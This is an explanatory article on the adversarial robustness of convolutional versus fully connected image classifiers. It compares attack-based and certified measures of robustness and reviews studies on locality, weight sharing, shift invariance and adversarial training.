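# Robustness of convolutional and fully connected networks under attack and under certification

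## The two kinds of network and two ways to measure robustness

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. In a fully connected network (also called a dense network or multilayer perceptron, MLP), each unit has a separate weight for every unit in the previous layer. In a convolutional network, the main layers apply the same small filters at every position of the image. With either kind, someone who knows the network can usually compute a tiny change to an image, often invisible to a person, that changes the answer.

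Convolutional networks are reputed to resist such changes better than fully connected ones, but this is hard to test. "Convolutional" covers several design choices that can be made separately, and nobody can compute robustness exactly for a network of useful size. Researchers instead rely on two estimates that err in opposite directions.

### From a full matrix to a convolution

A fully connected layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, adds a vector of constants $\beta$, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero:

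$$y = \sigma(Wx + \beta)$$

Training can set every entry of $W$ independently. A convolutional layer obeys the same formula with a much more restricted $W$, and a very small case is enough to see the restriction. Take five inputs arranged in a ring, so that the fifth sits next to the first, and one filter with three weights $a$, $b$ and $c$. Before the nonlinearity, each output depends on one input and its two neighbours:

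$$y_i = a\,x_{i-1} + b\,x_i + c\,x_{i+1}$$

As a matrix, the five equations are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} b & c & 0 & 0 & a \\ a & b & c & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & a & b & c & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & a & b & c \\ c & 0 & 0 & a & b \end{pmatrix}$$

Ten of the 25 entries are zero because each unit takes input from only a small window of the previous layer, a property called locality. The other fifteen repeat three numbers because the layer uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. A layer with locality but no weight sharing is called locally connected. It has the same ten zeros, but its other fifteen entries can differ.

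The ring is a simplification that makes the convolution circular. Practical networks more often pad the edges of the image with zeros, which removes the two corner entries. For a two-dimensional image with one colour channel, the matrix is made of blocks that each look like the matrix above, and the blocks repeat in the same pattern. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) gives the full matrix.

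At realistic sizes, a convolutional layer needs far fewer weights. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and connecting them fully to 1,000 units takes 784,000 weights. A convolutional layer with 32 filters of 5 by 5 takes 800 (leaving out the constants $\beta$ in both cases), yet it has 25,088 outputs if each filter produces one value per pixel. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would need about 19.7 million weights. Locality alone would cut that number to 627,200, and weight sharing reduces it to 800.

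The remaining component, pooling, has no weights. A pooling layer replaces a patch of neighbouring outputs with their average or maximum. The most drastic version, global average pooling, averages each feature over all positions before the final classification.

Pooling helps make a network shift invariant, meaning that its output does not change when the image is shifted. Convolution alone does not guarantee this. If the five inputs above move one place round the ring, the five outputs move one place too (mathematicians call this equivariance), and a final fully connected layer that treats the positions separately can still give a different answer. Averaging over all positions removes the effect of the shift, which makes the invariance exact on the ring. Real networks are only approximately invariant. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Equivalence of approximation by convolutional neural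 networks and fully-connected networks*, point out that zero padding and pooling after each layer both destroy exact equivariance, so they leave both out of their proofs. Experiments are needed to determine whether shift invariance helps or hurts against an attacker.

Weight sharing and locality can contribute very different amounts to a convolutional network's accuracy. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, built a network with eight convolutional layers and no pooling, then removed weight sharing, and then removed locality as well, which left a fully connected network. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy after 400 passes through the training data was 88.8% for the convolutional network, 86.1% without weight sharing and 64.8% for the fully connected network. Nearly all of the drop came with the loss of locality.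 These accuracies are for unperturbed images, and the ingredients could rank differently for robustness. Either way, comparing only a convolutional network with a fully connected one cannot show which ingredient was responsible for a difference between them.

### One function, two architectures

A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional network computes, because a convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with restrictions. Petersen and Voigtlaender show that, for convolutions that wrap around, a layer with $C$ channels on an image of $n$ positions becomes a fully connected layer of $C \cdot n$ units with at most $n^2$ times as many non-zero weights.

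They also prove the less obvious converse, that for every fully connected network with a single output, there is a convolutional network with roughly as many weights that reproduces this output at one chosen position. The filters may be as large as the image, so the theorem implies little about locality. But it does show that weight sharing alone limits what a network can represent less than one might expect, provided the network's answer may depend on a particular position. Global average pooling removes that possibility, and a convolutional network that ends with it and wraps around at the edges cannot represent a function whose output changes when the image is shifted.

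d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, carried out the conversion on an actual network. They trained a three-layer convolutional network to about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10, saved copies of it along the way, and rewrote each copy as a fully connected network by filling in the zeros and the repeated entries. Each rewritten network computes the same function as its original, so it also has exactly the same weaknesses to perturbation. Yet the same fully connected architecture, trained from ordinary random starting weights, reached only 55 to 58%.

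The fully connected network's accuracy depended on where its training started. Converting the convolutional network to a fully connected one before any training, then letting every weight change, gave an accuracy of about 62.5%. When the conversion came after about 20 passes through the data, the fully connected network ended up better than the convolutional one. Fully connected networks evidently have good solutions that ordinary training does not find.

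Any robustness advantage of convolution must therefore arise in one of two ways. Training may find different functions under the two designs, or the difference may come from the verifier, a program that tries to prove that no small perturbation changes the network's answer. Most verifiers work through the weights layer by layer, so they can produce different proofs for two networks that compute the same function.

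For example, suppose a network returns its input $x$ by computing $2x$ and $x$ separately and subtracting. For $x$ between −1 and 1, a verifier that tracks the range of each unit on its own gets −2 to 2 for the first and −1 to 1 for the second, so it gets −3 to 3 for the difference, although the true range is −1 to 1. Structure can also change how long a proof takes. Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018) observed in *CNN-Cert* that verifiers of the time often converted convolutional layers to fully connected ones first. Their own method worked on the convolutions directly, which made it up to 17 times faster than an earlier one, with similar or better bounds.

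### Perturbations and distances

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input, chosen to alter the classifier's answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, traces the subject to independent work by Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and Szegedy and colleagues in 2014.

Most of the literature measures the size of a perturbation $\delta$ with one of two norms. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$. The radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation size that the attacker may use.

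The same radius allows very different perturbations in the two norms. On a 784-pixel image with values from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by 0.1, a perturbation with Euclidean length 2.8. An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1 allows a change of 0.1 to a single pixel, or less than 0.004 to every pixel.

Ideally, we would know each image's distance to the decision boundary, that is, to the nearest point where another class ties for the top score. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) note in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that computing this distance exactly is intractable for deep networks. They contrast it with the top class score's lead over the next-highest score, which can be read directly from the output. Both are called the "margin" in the literature, which causes confusion. For a prediction, the word is best kept for the lead in scores,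 though for a linear classifier it traditionally means the gap that the classifier leaves between the classes.

An input can have a large lead and still be close to a decision boundary. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every lead ten times larger without moving any decision boundary.

The gradient connects the two quantities. Let $m$ be the margin at an image and $g$ its gradient, the list of rates at which the margin changes with each pixel. A small perturbation changes the margin by about $g \cdot \delta$. Within an $\ell_\infty$ radius $\varepsilon$, the worst perturbation moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the margin, and the total loss is $\varepsilon$ times $\|g\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Within an $\ell_2$ radius, the worst perturbation points straight against the gradient and costs $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.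 The boundary is where the loss equals the margin, which gives the estimate that Elsayed and colleagues build on:

$$\text{distance} \approx \frac{m}{\|g\|_q}, \qquad q = 2 \text{ for } \ell_2, \quad q = 1 \text{ for } \ell_\infty$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation, so a comparison of two architectures' robustness can depend on the norm and should specify it. As an invented example, suppose one network has a margin of 0.5 and a gradient with entries of size 0.01 at all 784 pixels. Then $\|g\|_2 = 0.28$ and $\|g\|_1 = 7.84$, and the estimated distances are 1.79 in $\ell_2$ and 0.064 in $\ell_\infty$. Suppose a second network has the same margin, but its gradient is nonzero at only four pixels, with entries of size 0.14. Its $\|g\|_2$ is also 0.28, but its $\|g\|_1$ is only 0.56, so its estimated $\ell_\infty$ distance is 0.89. By this estimate,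 the two networks are equally robust in $\ell_2$, but the second is fourteen times as robust in $\ell_\infty$.

For a linear classifier the estimate is exact. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so the true distance can be shorter or longer than the estimate. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for a ResNet-56, a common convolutional design with 56 layers. The margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07.

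To turn a margin into a guarantee, one needs a limit on how fast the scores can change anywhere. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function is the most by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the perturbation has Euclidean length $r$, the vector of scores moves by at most $L r$, and the difference between any two scores by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L r$ (the worst case lowers one score and raises the other equally). The answer therefore cannot change within the radius

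$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

In the plot by Brau and colleagues, a network built so that $L$ is at most one has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 at the same image, more than three times the distance at which the ResNet-56 fails.

A useful value of $L$ is hard to find for an ordinary trained network. Multiplying each layer's constant gives a valid bound, but usually one that is much too large. For example, if ten layers each stretch distances by a factor of at most 2, the bound is 1,024, and the guaranteed radius shrinks accordingly.

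### Between the attack and the certificate

The true robust accuracy of a network at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within $\varepsilon$. Measuring it on a test set requires determining, for each image, whether any such perturbation causes a misclassification. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so in practice exact methods become too slow to use as networks grow.

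An attack searches for a perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image. If the search fails, the image counts as robust, although a better search might have succeeded. Accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs still classified correctly after a given attack, is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and it can be a loose one. Boopathy and colleagues note that many defences withstood the attacks their inventors chose but later failed against attacks adapted to those defences.

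Certified accuracy errs the other way. It counts only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved safe within the radius. An image without a proof may be perfectly safe. For the same images, norm and radius,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

A certificate proves that the network's answer stays the same within the radius, but the lower bound also assumes that the image's true class does not change there, so that the answer stays correct. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) states this assumption explicitly, and also assumes that images of different classes lie at least $2\varepsilon$ apart.

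A certificate can also be wrong because of an error in the program that issues it. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues audited the reference code for one certification method. The code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than the certificate allowed.

Suppose that network A keeps 60% accuracy under a strong attack and has a certified accuracy of 30%, while for network B the figures are 50% and 40%. A reader of attack studies would rank A first, and a reader of certification studies would rank B first. Neither ranking is justified, because A's true robust accuracy lies between 30% and 60% and B's between 40% and 50%. A could be at 58% and B at 42%, or A at 33% and B at 48%.

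A stronger attack that brought A's accuracy below 40% would settle the comparison in B's favour, and a better verifier that raised A's certified accuracy above 50% would settle it in A's. More work on B alone could not settle it, because B's whole interval lies inside A's. The attack and the verifier together leave 10% of the images undecided for B and 30% for A, so B's interval is narrower, but this is not evidence that B is more robust.

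## Attacks on trained networks: where the claim comes from

An early direct measurement supports the belief that convolution protects against adversarial perturbations. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) trained a convolutional and a fully connected network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and estimated the smallest perturbation that would change each network's answer on each test image. The convolutional network required perturbations almost twice as large. A larger comparison in 2021 also found convolutional networks more robust, but it used a weaker attack. In both studies the networks differed in more than convolution, and some experiments on other designs suggest the opposite.

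### Measuring the distance to the boundary

DeepFool is an attack that applies the margin-over-gradient estimate several times in a row. With two classes, let $f(x)$ be the margin of the original answer and $g$ its gradient. Each step is the perturbation that would just reach the boundary if $f$ were linear:

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|g\|_2^2}\, g$$

After each step, DeepFool recomputes $f$ and $g$ at the new point, and it stops when the predicted class changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to every rival class at each step and moves toward the nearest. It then makes the whole perturbation 2% longer, because the steps often end on the boundary instead of beyond it.

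Suppose an image has a single pixel, $x = 3$, and the lead is $x^2 - 1$. The boundary is at $x = 1$, a distance of 2. The first three steps cover 1.33, 0.53 and 0.13, which leaves less than 0.01 to go, and the extra 2% then carries the image across. On real networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues usually needed fewer than three steps. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the nearest boundary point, so the distances it reports are upper bounds on the true ones.

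Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided the size of each perturbation by the size of the image in the same norm, then averaged over the test set. They also ran two older attacks, the slow optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM takes one step that moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. They used the smallest step that made a network misclassify 90% of the images.

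| MNIST | LeNet (convolutional) | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 1% | 1.7% |
| $\ell_2$, DeepFool | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| $\ell_2$, Szegedy and colleagues' method | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| $\ell_2$, FGSM | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| $\ell_\infty$, DeepFool | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| $\ell_\infty$, FGSM | 0.26 | 0.11 |

LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, is more robust than the fully connected network in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the norm and the attack. In $\ell_2$, the FGSM figure is five times the DeepFool figure for LeNet but only three and a half times for the fully connected network, so the FGSM results alone would exaggerate LeNet's advantage. In $\ell_\infty$, the norm for which FGSM was designed, the FGSM figure is about 2.7 times the DeepFool figure for both networks.

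Dividing by the size of the image makes little difference when both networks are tested on the same images, but averaging can matter more. If half of a network's images were at a relative distance of 0.02 and half at 0.38, the average would be 0.20, as for LeNet. A network with every image at 0.11 would have a lower average, but an attack at a radius of 0.05 would change none of its answers and half of the first network's. We therefore can't tell from the published averages which network would keep more of its answers at a given radius.

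The same study also shows how much convolutional networks differ from one another. On CIFAR-10, LeNet had 22.6% test error and a relative $\ell_2$ distance of 0.030. Network in Network, a later convolutional design, had about half the error (11.5%) but was easier to fool, with a distance of 0.023. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, GoogLeNet was also more accurate than CaffeNet but easier to fool.

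### Repeating the comparison with one-step attacks

A single pair of networks could differ by luck. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, trained 20 networks of each design from different random starting weights, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The designs were LeNet, a 50-layer convolutional network called ResNet50, and a fully connected network. They attacked all of them with FGSM at $\ell_\infty$ radii from 0 to 0.3 and computed the score

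$$R = \frac{1}{0.3\, f(0)} \int_0^{0.3} f(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

where $f(\varepsilon)$ is now the accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$. This is the average accuracy over the whole range as a fraction of the accuracy on clean (unperturbed) images, so a network that the attack never affected would score 1. After full training, the mean scores were:

| | LeNet | ResNet50 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
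| MNIST | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.097 | 0.139 | 0.034 |

The standard deviation over the 20 networks was at most 0.04, so luck in the starting weights does not explain the gap.

The CIFAR-10 scores are weaker evidence than they look. ResNet50 classified about 80% of the clean images correctly, so its score of 0.139 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 11% under attack, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Most of the radii tested are too large for CIFAR-10, where a common radius is 8/255, or about 0.03, a tenth of the largest radius here. Kunhardt and colleagues note that accuracy in some of the CIFAR-10 curves rises again at large radii, probably because the perturbation has saturated the image. The scores therefore depend heavily on how networks behave at radii larger than those needed to make them fail. The MNIST scores are well above chance and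 don't have this problem.

The order on CIFAR-10 also changed during training. After 10 passes through the data, the fully connected networks scored 0.064 and the LeNets 0.054. The fully connected networks were still slightly ahead after 25 passes. By the end, their score had fallen to 0.034 and the LeNets' had risen to 0.097.

That rise is hard to interpret because a single gradient step can fail for two reasons. The network may be robust, or its gradient at the image may not reflect how the loss changes slightly further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) reduces the second problem by taking many small steps within the radius and recomputing the gradient at each one. Kunhardt and colleagues considered FGSM sufficient for comparing datasets, their main purpose, and left PGD to future work. Their comparison of architectures therefore doesn't show how much of LeNet's advantage a stronger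 attack would remove.

### How accuracy falls at small radii

If convolution changed the basic mechanism of adversarial vulnerability, one might expect accuracy to fall along a differently shaped curve. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, found the same shape for both kinds of network. They trained thousands of randomly chosen networks on MNIST, some fully connected with one to four hidden layers and some convolutional, and attacked them with FGSM. For each network they computed the adversarial error, which is the accuracy on clean images minus the accuracy under attack. At small radii it followed a power law,

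$$\text{adversarial error} \approx A\,\varepsilon^{B}$$

with $B$ between 0.9 and 1.2 for linear, fully connected and convolutional models alike. When $B$ is 1, doubling the radius doubles the loss of accuracy.

In their explanation, a small perturbation reduces the margin roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so it changes the answer on images whose margin is below some threshold proportional to $\varepsilon$. Cubuk and colleagues treated the class scores as independent random numbers and showed that the density of margins then stays above zero as the margin approaches zero. The number of images below a small threshold is therefore proportional to the threshold, which gives $B = 1$. Scores in a trained network are not independent, but the measured margins had nearly the same distribution near zero.

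The exponent depended more on the attack than on the architecture. When the attack took one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, instead of away from the correct class, $B$ rose to between 1.8 and 2.5.

The two kinds of network can still differ in robustness because the multiplier $A$ can differ, and a network with twice the $A$ loses twice as much accuracy at every small radius. Cubuk and colleagues say that a better architecture can reduce the error without changing the form of the law. But their result makes it unlikely that convolution removes the cause of the errors at small radii, since both kinds of network leave many images with almost no margin.

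### Adversarial training

A ranking of ordinary networks may not hold for networks trained to resist attacks. Adversarial training adds perturbed images to the training data, usually recomputing them as the weights change. In a simpler version from 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained their two MNIST networks for five more passes on images that DeepFool had perturbed. They report that the distance to the decision boundary grew by about 50%. If both networks gained in that proportion, LeNet's distance was still the larger. The test errors also fell slightly, to 0.8% for LeNet and 1.5% for the fully connected network.

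The choice of training attack mattered a great deal. When FGSM images replaced DeepFool images, the errors rose to 4.4% and 4.9%, and in some experiments the distance to the boundary shrank. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that the FGSM perturbations were large enough to turn some digits into others.

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, trained convolutional and fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training. They also tested their own method, which keeps the rows of each weight matrix nearly orthogonal so that no layer stretches distances by much. The method was an early attempt to control a network's Lipschitz constant during training. In the fully connected network, Parseval training alone gave about as much robustness to FGSM as adversarial training did.

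The convolutional network, a wide ResNet, behaved differently:

| Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy | Ordinary training | Parseval training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.6% | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| FGSM, perturbation about 0.3% of image length | 90.2% | 93.0% | 91.2% |
| FGSM, perturbation about 2.2% of image length | 67.2% | 69.1% | 84.9% |

At the larger size, adversarial training performed much better than Parseval training. How the two methods compared therefore depended on the architecture, so a ranking of architectures under one method may not hold under the other. Cisse and colleagues compared training methods within each architecture and did not set out to rank the architectures. They included fully connected networks mainly to show that their method also works without convolution.

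The 84.9% probably overestimates true robust accuracy, because a one-step attack generated both the training and test images. Cubuk and colleagues found on ImageNet that one-step adversarial training helped against perturbations larger than 0.2/255 but did little against smaller ones. At 0.2/255, the convolutional network NASNet-A, with no adversarial training, lost less accuracy than two adversarially trained networks of older design.

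Cubuk and colleagues also trained with PGD while a program searched for robust convolutional architectures. The best one it found had 17% higher accuracy under PGD at a radius of 8/255 than an architecture chosen for clean accuracy by the same kind of search, even though they trained both adversarially. The more robust network was also smaller, with 3.5 million weights against 4.9 million. Convolutional designs can evidently differ a lot in robustness even after adversarial training, so the result of comparing one convolutional network with one fully connected network depends a lot on which convolutional network is used.

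### What else differed between the networks

In the three studies that trained named convolutional and fully connected networks, the two kinds also differed in other design features and often in how they were trained. The weight counts below are calculated from the layer sizes and exclude biases.

| Study | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Hidden layers of 500 and 150 units; 0.47 million weights | Two-layer LeNet | Same optimiser |
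| Cisse and colleagues | Four hidden layers of 2,048 units; 18.9 million weights on CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 50 passes for fully connected, 200 for convolutional |
| Kunhardt and colleagues | One hidden layer of 7,500 units; 23.1 million weights | LeNet; ResNet50 | 300 passes, but 125 for ResNet50 |

Kunhardt and colleagues chose 7,500 units so that the fully connected network would have about as many weights as ResNet50. This controls for size but not depth, and some evidence suggests that depth matters more. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compared convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10. Training was stopped early where necessary so that all three had a test error of about 35%. DeepFool needed clearly larger perturbations for two layers than for one, and slightly larger ones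 for three. Adding more filters to the one-layer network made almost no difference. ResNet50's higher score might therefore be partly due to its 50 layers. Depth is less likely to explain LeNet's lead in the DeepFool study, where both networks were shallow.

The architecture search by Cubuk and colleagues also suggests that the number of weights matters little. Among 9,360 adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack was only weakly related to the number of weights but strongly related to clean accuracy. Part of the relation to clean accuracy is automatic, because an image that a network already gets wrong cannot count as robust. Even among the networks with clean accuracy above 85%, accuracy under attack spanned a range of 22 percentage points.

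A small example from Fawzi and colleagues shows how two classifiers can agree on every clean image and differ greatly in robustness. The images have two by two pixels and contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. Those with a vertical line are also slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the brightness, while a quadratic one can do it by comparing neighbouring pixels to detect the line's direction. With a brightness offset of 0.05 per pixel, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1 is enough to fool the linear classifier, but fooling the quadratic one takes 0.71. Distances to the boundary are informative only alongside clean accuracy, because a classifier that always gives the same answer can never be made to change it, yet is useless.

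LeNet's test error on MNIST was only 0.7 percentage points lower than the fully connected network's, too small a difference to account directly for a doubling of the average distance. More plausibly, whatever made LeNet slightly more accurate also made it more robust. That could be convolution, pooling or some detail of training, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Weight sharing without local filters

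Convolution combines locality with weight sharing across positions. MLP-Mixer, an image classifier from 2021, keeps the weight sharing but has no locality beyond its initial step of cutting the image into square patches. It then alternates between two small fully connected networks. One processes each patch separately, with the same weights for every patch, and the other mixes information across all patches, however far apart. Because of this design, MLP-Mixer is not strictly a fully connected network, but it can be used to test whether robustness depends on local filters.

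Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, attacked publicly available networks with 20 steps of PGD on a set of ImageNet-style photographs. The vision transformer in their comparison also works on patches, but computes from the image itself how much each patch should draw on the others. They report how often the attack succeeded, and subtracting from 100% gives the accuracy under attack:

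| $\ell_\infty$ radius | 0 | 0.1/255 | 0.3/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.0% | 64.2% | 13.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Mixer-L/16 | 80.0% | 58.9% | 32.7% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 86.2% | 70.5% | 36.6% | 18.0% | 3.8% |
| Vision transformer B/16, trained on ImageNet only | 85.6% | 70.8% | 31.7% | 12.9% | 3.2% |

At a radius of 0.1/255, ResNet-50 is more accurate under attack than Mixer-L/16, the larger of the two Mixers (64.2% against 58.9%), but it has lost more of its clean accuracy (28.8 percentage points against 21.1). Accuracy under attack matters more for choosing which of the two to use at this radius. The drop from clean accuracy is a better measure of sensitivity to perturbation, though it favours inaccurate networks, which have less accuracy to lose. From 0.3/255 upwards, the Mixer does better on both measures.

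Which of the same two networks appears more robust in $\ell_2$ depends on the attack. DeepFool needed an average perturbation of 0.377 for Mixer-L/16 and 0.287 for ResNet-50. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation by optimisation, reversed the order, with 0.297 for the Mixer and 0.371 for ResNet-50. Each figure is an upper bound on the average perturbation needed, so the lower figure for each network is the better estimate. On this evidence, the two networks are about equally robust in $\ell_2$, at 0.297 for the Mixer and 0.287 for ResNet-50.

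Mixers did much worse against universal perturbations, which are single patterns designed to fool a network on most images. Patterns within a radius of 10/255 made both Mixers misclassify over 95% of the images, even when Benz and colleagues had computed the pattern on a different network. Patterns from other networks made ResNet-50 misclassify between 26% and 63%. Benz and colleagues had no clear explanation for the difference.

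They also warn that with public models it is nearly impossible to rule out influences other than architecture, and their own results include an example. A second ResNet-50, first trained on about a billion tagged images, was more accurate than the ordinary one on clean images (96.3%) but slightly less accurate under attack (60.6% at a radius of 0.1/255 and 9.8% at 0.3/255). Training data alone changed the results, although by less than the gap between ResNet-50 and the Mixers at 0.3/255.

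To get closer to the cause, Benz and colleagues trained a convolutional and a fully connected network of nearly equal size (4.6 and 4.8 million weights) on just two images, one with a vertical black stripe centred on a grey background and the other with a horizontal stripe. This time the fully connected network was more robust. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed a perturbation of length 25.1 to fool it, compared with 12.6 for the convolutional network. A second $\ell_2$ attack needed 25.4 and 17.4, respectively.

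The perturbations also differed. The attack on the fully connected network drew mainly one stripe in the centre, in the direction of the other class, while the attack on the convolutional network drew faint stripes all over the image. Benz and colleagues attribute this to shift invariance, which Singla, Ge and colleagues had linked to lower robustness earlier that year, because an attacker can put a stripe in many places if the network recognises it anywhere. They call the link vague. The task shows that convolution can reduce robustness when the networks have about the same number of weights and learn from the same images, but with only two training images it cannot show how much the link matters for photographs.

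## Experiments that change one ingredient at a time

LeNet differs from a fully connected network in several ways at once, so even if it is more robust overall, one of its ingredients could reduce robustness while another more than compensates. Separating these effects requires networks that differ in a single ingredient. Such networks are hard to build because removing weight sharing multiplies the number of weights, and enlarging the filters changes both locality and the weight count. In most of the experiments that come close, shift invariance lowers robustness, local filters mainly change what the perturbations look like, and average pooling over larger feature maps slightly improves robustness.

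### Shift invariance

Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, began with a task even simpler than the two stripes of Benz and colleagues. One class is a single image of a white dot on a grey background, and the other is the same image with a black dot. They trained a fully connected network and a shift-invariant convolutional network to tell the two apart, then attacked both. The perturbation needed to fool the fully connected network had a Euclidean length close to 1 for images of any size, while the convolutional network needed a length of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels.

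These numbers can be worked out by setting grey to 0, the white dot to 1 and the black dot to −1. An attack on the fully connected network has to erase the dot, a change of length 1. The shift-invariant network must give the same output wherever the dot is, and on this task it ends up classifying images by their total brightness. Subtracting $1/d$ from each of the $d$ pixels in a white-dot image brings the total to zero, a change of length only $\sqrt{d \cdot 1/d^2} = 1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Singla and colleagues prove the brightness rule only for infinitely wide networks, but their trained networks behaved similarly.

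The next experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The fully connected networks had one to three hidden layers. The convolutional networks had one convolutional layer that wraps around at the edges, followed by global average pooling, which makes them exactly shift invariant. Shift consistency, which measures how often a network keeps its answer after a random shift, was only 16 to 21% for the fully connected networks. Both kinds were about equally accurate on clean images, but the fully connected networks kept more of their accuracy under PGD in both norms, especially at large radii.

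The attack took only ten steps from one random starting point, which is weak by current standards. More steps could not raise the measured robustness of the convolutional networks, because every perturbation that fooled them would still count as a failure. They could still change the ranking if the weak attack overestimated the robustness of the fully connected networks by more than that of the convolutional ones.

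This result and the DeepFool study, in which LeNet was the more robust network on the same digits, can both be right if convolution helps robustness on MNIST but full shift invariance hurts it. LeNet is not shift invariant, because it ends in fully connected layers instead of global average pooling. The results of Kunhardt and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this one. Their ResNet50 does pool globally, and it scored far above the fully connected networks on MNIST, but it was also much deeper, and the attack was the one-step FGSM.

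The cleanest experiment by Singla and colleagues changes only the padding. They gave a network 1,000 filters of 28 by 28 pixels, the full size of an MNIST image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one position, so the layer is a fully connected layer with 1,000 units. Padding the image with a wrapped-around copy of itself lets the filters slide, and the network averages each filter's outputs over all positions. A padding of 4 gives 5 by 5 positions, and a padding of 28 gives 29 by 29.

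| Padding | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift consistency | 18.1% | 18.1% | 15.1% | 21.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% | 71.5% | 97.8% |

(Consistency stops just short of 100% presumably because 28 positions in each direction would already cover every shift, so the network counts one row and one column twice.)

The more shift-invariant networks were less robust in both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. All eight networks have the same number of weights and none has local filters, so neither size nor locality can explain the difference. This is stronger evidence than any comparison of LeNet with a fully connected network. However, the result is limited to one-layer networks with ordinary training on centred digits, where recognising a digit in any position has little use.

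On harder images, Singla and colleagues had to go back to comparing whole architectures. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, ResNets were much more accurate than fully connected networks on clean images but less accurate under attack, most clearly at large radii. On CIFAR-10, they compared five ResNets with two less shift-invariant networks, AlexNet and Sparse-MLP. AlexNet is an older convolutional network that also ends in fully connected layers, and Sparse-MLP is a three-layer fully connected network trained with Neyshabur's method for making such networks learn local connections. Shift consistency was above 75% for every ResNet, 35% for AlexNet and 29% for Sparse-MLP. AlexNet and Sparse-MLP were less accurate on clean images, but their accuracy fell much more slowly as the attack radius grew.

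The pattern was similar on ImageNet. AlexNet was much more robust than the other convolutional networks and had a consistency of 78%, compared with more than 85% for the others. Two vision transformers, with consistencies of 78% and 84%, were more robust than two ResNets with 87% and 88%. Some researchers had attributed adversarial vulnerability to batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs during training. That can't be the whole explanation, because AlexNet was also more robust than VGG networks that didn't use batch normalisation. But AlexNet, transformers and ResNets differ in many other ways, so these results show only a correlation between shift invariance and vulnerability.

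### Data on which shift invariance helps

Making a network shift invariant is similar to training a fully connected network on every shifted copy of every image. More training data usually helps robustness, but Singla and colleagues suspected that these copies hurt it by making the data spread into more dimensions. To test this, they built two artificial datasets in which each example is a signal of 2,000 numbers.

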